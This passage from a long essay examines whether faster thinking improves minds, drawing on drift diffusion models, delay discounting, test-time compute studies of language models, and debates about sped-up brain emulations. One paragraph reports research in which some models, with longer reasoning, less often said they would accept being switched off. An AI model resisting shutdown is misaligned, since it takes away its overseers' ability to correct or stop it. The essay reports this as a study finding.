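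where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as z grows. A low threshold gives a hasty decision, and a high one gives a careful decision:

| Process | Threshold, z | Errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Careful | 1.5 | 5% | 1.36 |
| Careful, run ten times faster | 1.5 | 5% | 0.14 |
| More careful still, run ten times faster | 2.35 | 1% | 0.23 |

At the same speed, the careful process makes far fewer errors than the hasty one but takes almost six times as long. Running a process ten times faster multiplies both the drift and the variance of the noise, σ², by ten. The evidence goes through the same ups and downs in a tenth of the time, so the error rate doesn't change. The third process is therefore more careful and quicker than the hasty one. The fourth takes as long as the hasty one, and the extra time lowers its error rate to about 1 per cent.

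The main reply that proponents of the singularity can make to the praise of slow thinking is that a mind can be both fast and careful. Critics admire a high threshold, meaning that a mind waits for enough evidence before it decides, and the faster machinery that proponents predict would let a mind reach a high threshold sooner. Yudkowsky's machine designers were careful in this sense, since they took two years of their own time over every doubling of speed. But fast machinery doesn't guarantee careful decisions. The owners of a fast machine could keep its threshold low to get answers even sooner, and there is a similar choice in how long to let an AI model think.

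In the model, a faster mind also differs from a better one. If the careful process runs twice as fast, it takes 0.68 units of time and still has a 5 per cent error rate. If its drift doubles while the noise stays the same, it takes 0.75 units, but its error rate falls to about 0.2 per cent. The times are similar, so a psychologist who measured only response times could easily confuse the two.

This may explain the link between quick reactions and high test scores. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* reports that researchers have repeatedly found higher drift rates in more intelligent people. Drift rate in these studies reflects how strong the evidence is relative to the noise. The people who reacted fastest in Glasgow may therefore have been extracting clearer evidence, not just running the same mental program faster.

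Slow answers can also have more than one cause. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence across Different Content and Process Domains?* reports that older people require more evidence before deciding (a higher threshold) and spend longer on steps outside the decision itself, such as pressing the button. Their drift rates, which measure how quickly they accumulate evidence, did not generally decline with age, although they were lower on some tasks.

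Psychologists developed the model for quick choices, but solving a matrix problem involves many small decisions and a search for the rule. The numbers therefore illustrate the reply but do not predict how much a faster machine would gain on hard problems.

### Solving a problem after a break

Longer deliberation helps only if the evidence drifts towards the right answer. If the drift is zero, the process is wrong half the time at any threshold, and raising the threshold only makes it slower. Vinge's sped-up dog would be in roughly this position at a chessboard. If a mistaken assumption makes the evidence drift the wrong way, so that a is −1, a process with a threshold of 1.5 is wrong 95 per cent of the time. A mind working from such an assumption might do better to stop and come back later.

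Psychologists call the benefit of such a break incubation. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira that used a puzzle about a cheap necklace. The solver has four chains of three links each and must join them into a single loop for no more than 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. Most people try to join the chains end to end, which costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to connect the others.

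Silveira interrupted people thirteen minutes after they had got stuck on a puzzle. Some went back to it after a short questionnaire, and others took a four-hour break first. People who take a break from this puzzle after struggling with it are more likely to solve it later.

Psychologists disagree about why breaks help. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, argues that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people take the break immediately after seeing the problem, before they have had much chance to go wrong. In Gilhooly's own experiments, people had to think of new uses for ordinary objects. He concludes that unconscious work explains the results better than people secretly thinking about the problem during the break or forgetting unhelpful ideas.

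*Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period* lists relaxation, forgetting and a change of approach as other ways a break could help, none of which requires unconscious work. A major review confirmed that breaks help, according to *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, but found that the effect varied with the type of problem, the length of the break and what people did during it. A more sceptical paper, *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States in Theories of Mental Activity?*, says that experimenters find the effect inconsistently and cannot always rule out conscious thinking during the break.

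Even if incubation is real, it is only a partial problem for the proponents' reply. Unconscious work is still work by the brain, so a machine running ten times faster could do four hours of it in 24 minutes. If a break helps through forgetting, a program could immediately delete its notes or give the problem to a fresh copy of itself. A machine would have to wait in real time only if the break helped by exposing the solver to something new, such as a chance remark.

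Incubation counts against the idea that a mind should use all its extra speed to think without interruption. A machine that stuck to one line of thought would reach a dead end sooner, and might then stay stuck for the equivalent of years.

### Learning from new experience

The reply is more seriously limited when the evidence comes from outside the mind. The careful process finishes ten times sooner only if its evidence arrives ten times faster. That may be possible when the evidence comes from memory or calculation, but a doctor waiting to see whether a drug works can't hurry the patient's body. If the evidence arrives at its old rate, any machine takes about 1.36 units of time to reach a threshold of 1.5. A faster machine can then do little to stop the hasty process from getting its answer first. Hutter's faster agent is in this position, because it has longer to reason about each observation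 but gets no more observations.

Experience also improves how a mind uses evidence. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* combines the drift diffusion model with learning over many trials. As practice strengthens the useful signal, the signal-to-noise ratio rises towards a ceiling that depends on how noisy the input is. The learner needs both trials and time to think to get near that ceiling.

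The same paper gives a formula for the rate of correct answers, which in simplified form is

correct answers per unit of time = (1 − error rate)/(decision time + other time).

Suppose every trial also includes two units of time not spent thinking, such as the wait for the next question. At normal speed, the careful process gives about 0.28 correct answers per unit of time. At ten times the speed, it gives about 0.45. A tenfold gain in thinking speed therefore produces only 57 per cent more correct answers, and the same increase in trials to learn from. Experiments create the same kind of bottleneck in biology.

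### Whether intelligent people are more patient

Patience also means being willing to wait for something better, and a quick thinker can be patient in this sense. Psychologists measure the opposite tendency, delay discounting, which Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, define as preferring smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones. Researchers often describe a person's choices with the formula

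V = A/(1 + kD),

where V is what a reward of size A is worth to the person now if it will arrive after a delay of D. For someone whose k is 0.01 per day, £100 in a hundred days is worth £50 today. A more patient person has a lower k and would want more than £50 to give up the later payment.

Shamosh and Gray combined the results of 24 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to discount later rewards less, though the average correlation was weak (−0.23). If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people will be the more patient one about 57 times out of 100. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* explains that the correlation was weaker in studies where people had only a chance of receiving the money they chose. It also describes early research by Walter Mischel and a colleague on whether children would wait for a better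 sweet. Children who were more willing to wait tended to have higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.29.

Part of the link could exist because comparing rewards at different dates takes some reasoning. *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting* tested whether working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explained the link. Among 103 healthy adults, those with better working memory or higher general intelligence tended to make more patient choices. But once the researchers accounted for general intelligence, working memory explained no more of the differences in patience.

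Waiting is not always wise, and Basile and Toplak (2015) tried to allow for this in a later study, *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence*. They gave 99 university students a series of choices between sooner and later rewards and scored the answers in four ways. One score counted only choices where waiting would bring a better return than simple interest, so it measured good judgement about when to wait. On all four scores, students who waited for the larger reward tended to be more intelligent and to think more about the future consequences of their actions.

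These studies make it unlikely that more intelligent people tend to be less patient. They are weaker evidence about machines, whose patience would depend on their goals and training as well as their intelligence. The studies also did not test thinking speed, which matters because the same delay would feel longer to a faster mind.

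## AI models given more time to think

Engineers can test whether an AI model reasons better when it runs faster, or when it thinks for longer at the same speed, by comparing its answers. Psychologists cannot easily speed up a person's brain to run the same test.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it can give a question more thought only by producing more tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) divides the methods into three groups:

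- sequential: the model writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the last;
- parallel: the model makes many separate attempts, and a vote or a checker picks one;
- internal: the model itself adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), none of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Extra thinking time therefore adds no new knowledge unless the model can use tools, such as a web search. The methods differ in how much they gain from a faster model. A company with enough chips can run a thousand attempts in parallel in the time one takes, but a chain of reasoning a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as long unless the model runs faster.

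### Clock rates and words per second

A common argument that AI already thinks far faster than people compares chips with brain cells. The connections between brain cells typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, so the chip seems to be at least ten million times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post, explains why this is misleading. As *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out, nothing useful happens in one tick. Nvidia's A100 chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to complete even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network. It needs about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A typical language model has around 100 layers, with at least two of these multiplications in each, and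 has to do them in order:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token.

That comes to 50 tokens a second. The chip can work on many conversations during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any single train of thought, because each token depends on the ones before it. In the discussion below the post, its author estimates that 50 tokens is perhaps twenty words, while a person typing quickly produces about one word a second. By this measure the model is twenty times faster than a person, not ten million times. The comparison is crude, since people do a good deal of thinking between words.

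Chess is a counterexample to one reader's reply that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. In 1997, programs on ordinary computers could play at the level of the best humans only if they had far more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion at normal speed, but it needed a supercomputer.

Larger models tend to produce each token more slowly, partly because they often have more layers. The chips also have to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token, and a larger model has more weights. The chip-maker Cerebras attributes most of the delay to this memory traffic. Its *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes the company's remedy, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer with enough memory to keep the weights on the chip.

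The tendency has exceptions. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees large customers more than 100 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three related models, and more than 80 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive, but only 70 from GPT-5.6 Terra, which is priced between them.

### Paying for the same answer sooner

A company that wants a faster service can switch to a smaller model and accept worse answers. OpenAI sells one for programmers, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which its *Speed* page describes as "a separate fast, less-capable" model. In a fast mode, the customer pays more to run the same model at higher speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from Claude Opus 5.5, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". A separate effort setting controls how many tokens the model uses on an answer. Customers can therefore change how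 fast a model thinks without changing how much it thinks. In the drift diffusion model, thinking faster corresponds to faster machinery, and thinking more corresponds to a higher threshold.

The extra speed can be expensive. When Anthropic launched fast mode in February 2026, it cost six times the normal price, or $150 instead of $25 for a million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). The fast price for the newer Opus 5.5 is $40. Anthropic recommends fast mode for work such as live debugging, where a person is waiting for each response, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone.

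OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced that selected customers could run GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips up to fourteen times faster than normal, at up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras tested the service on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work, and reported that the model finished 5.6 times sooner with no loss of quality. If the chips were fourteen times faster throughout, the formula for a partial speed-up implies that about 12 per cent of the original time went on steps they could not speed up. Cerebras was testing its own product, but the same model is unlikely to have given worse answers just because it ran on faster chips.

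Cerebras also reports that Ultrafast answered 2,500 difficult exam questions in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. This is weaker evidence about speed, because the two models may have written answers of different lengths.

Fast modes make a model quicker without making it more capable, but when there is a deadline, the added speed also lets the model do more reasoning. Suppose an engineer has one minute to find out why a website has failed. At 750 tokens a second, the model can write 45,000 tokens of reasoning in that minute, compared with about 3,200 at a fourteenth of the speed. Whether the engineer gets a better answer depends on how much the extra 41,800 tokens help.

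### Accuracy against thinking time

OpenAI's o1 made long chains of reasoning famous in 2024, and researchers soon measured the gains on models that anyone could download. One of these, s1, solved 57 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, when it used about 7,300 thinking tokens. But *s1* (2025) reports that the gains eventually flatten out. Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns too. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes research in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from ten attempts to a hundred helped about as much as going from one to ten.

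In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) traced the curve for s1 and a small version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, using the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. If a model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it going, and when the budget ran out they made it answer.

| Thinking tokens | R1 (small version) | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
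| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

R1 gained 18 points from its first 3,500 extra tokens but only 9 from the next 8,000. At these rates, a model that ran fourteen times faster would reach the same best score much sooner.

The fall at the end is poor evidence that longer thinking does harm. One problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points, so R1's drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues' counts of changed answers are also inconsistent. They report that between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, R1 changed 79 right answers to wrong ones and 24 wrong answers to right ones. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers, but R1 had only about 33 to lose. The rise is more believable because other studies have found the same pattern.

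### Ten attempts and a checker

The value of extra attempts depends on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, its attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so with ten attempts the model succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

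Now suppose the question is yes-or-no, nothing can check the answer, and the model is right 40 per cent of the time. The only way to combine the attempts is by majority vote. With eleven attempts, the vote is right only 25 per cent of the time, because the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one and voting amplifies that tendency.

| Attempts | 30% right, reliable checker | 40% right, majority vote | 60% right, majority vote |
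|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 98% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 98% |

Extra speed lets a model make more attempts in the same time, which helps greatly when there is a way to check the answers. Without one, choosing the most common answer can reinforce an error. A user who sees a large majority of a hundred attempts agree will probably trust the result more than a single answer, even when that result is more likely to be wrong. Choosing the most common answer is safer on questions with many possible answers, where a model that is right 40 per cent of the time may still get the correct result because its mistakes are spread across different wrong answers.

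Checkers can also make mistakes, which limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, and the model's owner uses the first solution the checker accepts. If the model is right 30 per cent of the time, the accepted solution will be correct about 90 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 1 per cent of the time, as it might be on a very hard problem, the accepted solution will be correct about 17 per cent of the time. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't raise either percentage.

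### Unsolved problems in mathematics

The proof language Lean provides an unusually reliable check on mathematical proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes using it to test models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them as especially interesting and difficult, and Paul Erdős posed most of them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, in about 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

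Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to its set-up. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report the results for every problem that it attempted at least twice:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
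| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved five problems in all. It found a counterexample to Problem 1, a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more yields more solutions. Problems 548 and 571 support this conclusion, since a single attempt at either could easily have failed.

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent, but the successes were concentrated in five problems. It solved two problems every time and most of the others never. If every attempt had had the same 7 per cent chance, it would have solved about a dozen problems. The calculation for ten attempts assumed a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt. If the chance is close to zero, repetition achieves almost nothing. It is also expensive. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, of which the successful ones accounted for less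 than $5,000.

A different model may solve problems that the same model would not solve with more attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in the large collection of proofs that OpenAI had published that month from an unreleased model. That model probably solved some problems on which Astra had failed several times, but the comparison is not direct because OpenAI's methods differed from Epoch's.

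A model can gain from a second attempt without a new kind of ability. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs on an earlier set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the two runs solved eight different problems in total.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Most questions have no proof checker, so a model that reasons about them for longer must rely on its own judgement of whether it is getting closer to the answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed tasks on which that judgement fails, so accuracy falls as thinking time rises.

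The researchers varied the thinking time in two ways. In some tests, they told the model how much to think. In others, they let it decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Comparing answers to the same question stops hard questions from distorting the result, but a model may still write more because it is already confused. The tests that set the amount of thinking are therefore better evidence that the extra thinking itself made the answers worse.

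One task was to count two things, such as an apple and an orange, when the question also included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning, whether the researchers or the model chose the length. On questions with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 to 30 per cent as its reasoning got longer, but only when it chose the length itself, so its long answers may have been a symptom of confusion. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

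The o3 model seemed instead to be misled by questions that looked familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that stated the odds of a shared birthday "in a room" and then asked how many rooms there were. The models often tried to apply the famous puzzle's complicated solution. With a set reasoning budget, o3 did better when the researchers added more distracting material, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

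In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated strongly with the real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades much less well. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers gave the model examples of eight or sixteen real students with their grades. Like Hutter's sped-up agent, the model had plenty of time to reason but too little information, and these few examples helped it more than thousands of extra tokens of reasoning.

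Results on logic puzzles were less regular. As the reasoning budget increased, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, then fell, then recovered. When the models chose how long to reason, their longest answers tended to be the least accurate. In many of these answers, the models tested one arrangement after another and questioned sound deductions.

Thinking time also affected models' answers to questions about their own future. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 per cent of its answers, but with the most reasoning it did so in 47 per cent. For o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent. The questionnaire did not test how the models would act, and answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend. The results don't support the idea that longer reflection reliably moves a model towards the values its makers want.

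Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their results don't show how often longer thinking hurts in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failure on existing tests, mostly questions about pictures and diagrams. They cut off a model's reasoning after every step and made it answer immediately, which showed when the model first had the right answer and whether it kept it. They called overthinking verbose if the model kept reasoning needlessly but still finished with the right answer, and harmful if its reasoning went from the right answer to a wrong one.

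On mathematics problems with diagrams, a model called MM-Eureka scored 38.6 per cent when it answered immediately and 48.2 per cent after its usual reasoning. It would have scored 59.5 per cent if it had always stopped at its first right answer. Reasoning therefore raised its score by 9.6 percentage points, but the model lost a further 11.3 points by continuing past right answers.

However, knowing when to stop would require the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues in effect gave the model many attempts and a perfect checker, so a model that wavered between two answers would get credit as soon as it reached the right one. They argue that if the early correct answers were lucky guesses, harmful overthinking should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Instead, it affected 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 24 per cent of open ones. This is a good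 reason to doubt that the early answers were all luck, but it doesn't help a model choose which answer to keep. Methods that cut reasoning short removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but did not reduce the harmful kind.

It is less clear whether the most capable models of late 2026 still do this. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and both 2026 studies used open models well below the current best. Laboratories may have trained their newer models to stop sooner or to ignore distractions. Astra's longest successful attempt at an Erdős problem took 84 hours, which shows that long reasoning does not always fail. But Astra could submit only proofs that passed Lean, which would have rejected any mistaken argument however long Astra had spent on it.

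## A person emulated at ten thousand times human speed

A speed-up could improve a mind's answers and still make its life worse. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that imagines a human brain emulated on a computer and sped up by a factor of 10,000. The emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend with an ordinary body dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours". In that time, the emulation could order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

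"Several hours" is generous, since a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes for the emulation. Longer waits are more serious:

| Outside time | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 week |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 27 years |
| 1 week | 192 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years |

An emulation would live through eighty years by its own clock in just under three days of ordinary time. Its thoughts would be no better than a person's, so the example isolates the effect of speed.

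### Waiting for a reward

More intelligent people tend to be slightly more patient, but we can infer little from that about a mind for which the same delay lasts ten thousand times longer. To see what could go wrong, suppose the emulation discounts later rewards by 5 per cent per subjective year, so that a reward y subjective years away is worth 1/1.05^y of its full value now. The last column of the table instead uses the formula from research on delay discounting, V = A/(1 + kD), with k set at 0.05 per subjective year.

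| Outside delay | Value to an ordinary person at 5% | Value to the emulation at 5% | Value to the emulation, V = A/(1 + kD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | almost 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 day | 99.99% | 26% | 42% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 0.009% | 9% |
| 1 year | 95% | effectively nothing | 0.2% |

At a steady discount rate of 5 per cent per subjective year, the emulation would rather have a penny now than £100 in a calendar week. The other formula is gentler because the discount for each extra year shrinks as the delay grows, but it still makes a reward a calendar year away nearly worthless. Unless the emulation's patience grew with its speed, it would be very short-sighted about the outside world. To treat outside delays as a person does, it would have to cut its discount rate to about 0.0005 per cent per subjective year.

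This is an illustration, not a prediction. Only some of the reasons people discount the future depend on subjective time. A dislike of waiting would probably grow with speed, and so would doubt about whether one will still want the reward after 27 subjective years. The risk that a borrower goes bankrupt before next week would stay the same. But the emulation would have little reason to save, because £100 in a bank that pays 5 per cent a year would take 10,000 subjective years to earn £5.

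The obvious reply is that engineers who can run a brain on a computer can also adjust it. They might lower its discount rate, slow it down or pause it. A paused mind experiences no delay, so a reward next week would keep its full value. These remedies would probably work, but a mind competing with other fast minds would give its rivals 14 months of thinking for every hour it spent paused, and it would have to trust somebody to restart it. An emulation that was already impatient might also see no point in becoming patient for rewards it hardly valued, so it would be safer to set the discount rate before switching the emulation on.

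According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom mentions two other ways to cope with a slow world, having a tiny body or living in a virtual world. A tiny body would help because things happen faster at small scales. A cup that fell one millimetre would land in less than two and a half minutes of the emulation's time. A virtual world could run at the emulation's speed, so life inside it would feel normal, as in Hutter's uniform speed-up. This would relieve the boredom but also give the emulation less reason to care what happened outside.

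### Contemplation as a means and as an end

Proponents of fast minds can reply that an emulation that experiences 27 years every day has more time for contemplation than any monk. Whether this is a good reply depends on why patience and contemplation are valuable.

If taking time over a decision is valuable because it leads to a better one, a person emulated at ten thousand times human speed could still get that benefit. The emulation could sleep on a decision every night for years and still answer within hours. The exceptions are decisions that depend on news from outside, which would arrive no faster.

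But many philosophers have thought contemplation good for its own sake. In Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that it is the best human activity. By contemplation he means dwelling on truths one already understands, which he thinks is more pleasant than searching for them. He adds that we can keep it up more continuously than any practical activity, that it requires little equipment, and that it produces nothing beyond itself. An emulation could do a great deal of it.

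It is less clear whether more contemplation would be better. Aristotle observes that a person can walk quickly or start to enjoy something quickly, but cannot enjoy it quickly. Building a temple is incomplete until the end, whereas seeing is complete at every moment. If contemplation is like seeing in this way, speeding it up would fit more of it into a day without improving it. In Book I he says that a good thing is no better for lasting forever, just as something white is no whiter for lasting a long time. He also thinks happiness requires a complete life, which the emulation would have by its own clock.

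The German philosopher Josef Pieper gives a stronger reason for doubt in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948). He describes leisure as a receptive, unhurried attitude, which free time makes possible but does not guarantee. Rest that people take only to work better afterwards is still part of work. An emulation that a company bought to write a thesis every afternoon might have centuries of time and no leisure. Speed removes the shortage of time, but Pieper did not think that this was the main obstacle to contemplation.

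### Sharing time with slower people

Patience can also be a way of sharing time with someone. A father who waits for his small daughter to finish a sentence gives her some of his time, and the same amount passes for her. The emulation's extra time to contemplate would not preserve this, and would instead separate it from other people. A child's four-second sentence would last the emulation 11 hours, and an hour's dinner with a friend would last 14 months.

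Hutter expects that fast minds might choose to give people information only as quickly as people could absorb it. He thinks this would work only briefly before intelligent interaction became impossible. But his fast minds keep accelerating, and an emulation running at a fixed speed might manage better. People have kept up friendships through letters that took months to arrive, and the emulation could be an attentive friend by treating each sentence from a person as a letter. The friendship would still be more like correspondence than spending time together.

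The emulation could also slow down to human speed to share an evening fully with a human friend, but any fast friends would be four and a half years older when it returned from a four-hour visit. Emulations running at the same speed could still be good friends to each other. The difficulty comes from the difference in speed, so it would be most painful for the first few emulations and the people who had known them before.

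### A mind that becomes a repeating loop

In discussing immortality, Vinge worried that a mind of fixed capacity would become a repeating tape loop. This worry would apply to the emulation within months, since it would live three thousand years in about 110 outside days. It would in one way be worse off than an immortal living at normal speed, because it would have less than four months of outside news to follow in that time instead of three thousand years of history. Much would depend on whether it lived among other fast minds that produced art, fashions and inventions at its own pace.

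Nobody has lived long enough to test Vinge's claim. Forgetting might make repetition less of a problem, since a reader who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again. Repetition might also matter less to Aristotle's contemplative, who is content to return to the same truths, than to someone who lives for discovery.

Vinge sees a problem even if the mind escapes the loop by growing. Once it becomes great enough and looks back, he asks, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" The later mind would include everything the original was, but vastly more. So an emulation might escape monotony only by becoming someone who no longer cared about the things it had wanted a longer life for.

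### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that this kind of loss is a reason not to begin. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises human abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those levels. Becoming as fast as today's best sprinters would be moderate enhancement, while far surpassing Usain Bolt would be radical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that some people also describe moving a mind into a computer as radical enhancement, so Bostrom's emulation would qualify even before anyone sped it up.

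Agar starts from what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. In *Humanity's End*, as quoted by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), he concludes that species-relativism "justifies rejecting radical enhancement". This conclusion needs another premise, because posthumans might value their own lives as highly as we value ours. Agar supplies one in a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, where he argues that we should judge enhancements by human standards.

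He also distinguishes two kinds of value in our abilities. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Chess can bring prize money, which is an external good because the player could in principle get it some other way. Planning a strategy and thinking carefully about an endgame are internal goods, which exist only in playing the game. An enhancement could increase the external goods while destroying the internal ones.

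This argument is unusually weak when applied to speed alone. Two emulations playing each other at the same speed would make the same kinds of plans and mistakes as two people, and would presumably enjoy the game as much. If an emulation played a person, it would win more often, but three minutes of its opponent's thinking would last three weeks for it, so the harm again comes from the difference in speed.

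*Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) summarises three more of Agar's worries. Radically enhanced people might find their old lives so dull and irrelevant that they would in effect become different people. They might claim a higher moral status than ordinary people and treat them the way people now treat animals. And ordinary people might lose interest in science and sport once the best work was beyond their understanding.

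The worry about identity is easy to see in this case, because after one week of ordinary time the emulation would have lived 192 years since leaving its family. The worry about understanding is less serious. A human mind could make the emulation's discoveries, so a person could in principle follow them, although each day would bring 27 years of new work to read.

Agar also argues for caution. According to Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, Agar thinks advocates of radical enhancement should have to show that bad outcomes are avoidable and that a good outcome is very probable, not just possible. Bronstein shares Agar's doubt that posthumans would keep our values and relationships, and suggests defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of "social reproduction". By that definition, an emulation that lived through a human generation every day would struggle to remain part of our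 species, even if its mind were an exact copy of a human one.

Blackford is less convinced, and doubts that there are enough universal human values to settle the question. He suggests that it may be human to resent our limits and want to exceed them, and points out that most of Agar's worries would apply even if the enhanced person remained human. He still prefers gradual change, because he thinks it would be a serious problem if people and posthumans lost the spontaneous empathy that people now feel for each other.

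Blackford is equally critical of the opposite view. Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) argues that human happiness is a worthwhile goal only if it serves a cosmic purpose, which includes creating intelligent beings that never stop evolving. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt a goal that serves none of their existing values. The same question applies to anyone who thinks a faster mind is better in itself.

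A review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that computers have already enhanced our intellectual abilities far beyond anything possible in the eighteenth century, and asks whether having them would have made Descartes's mathematical genius any less valuable. This is a fair challenge to Agar's definition, but a computer user still lives at the same speed as everyone else and can still spend time with friends.

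Brennan accepts Agar's worries but thinks repeated moderate enhancements could avoid them. Each generation would be enhanced a little more than its parents, and the whole population would adjust before anyone was enhanced further. No single person would change radically. Brennan admits that this would be slow and that the people who began it would probably not see the result.

A gradual increase in thinking speed might not stay slow. If a doubling counts as moderate, fourteen moderate steps would take people past a factor of 10,000. Suppose that each generation takes 25 years of its own time to raise children who think twice as fast. The first generation takes 25 outside years, the second twelve and a half, and so on, as in Yudkowsky's series. All fourteen generations would take just under fifty outside years, and the last seven would take less than five months. Those who took part would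 experience the change as gradual, but anyone who stayed at the original speed would see it end very suddenly.

### Whether the present speed is best

Someone may agree with Agar only because they are used to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60 per cent of the customers with the more reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58 per cent chose to keep it and under 6 per cent chose the better one.

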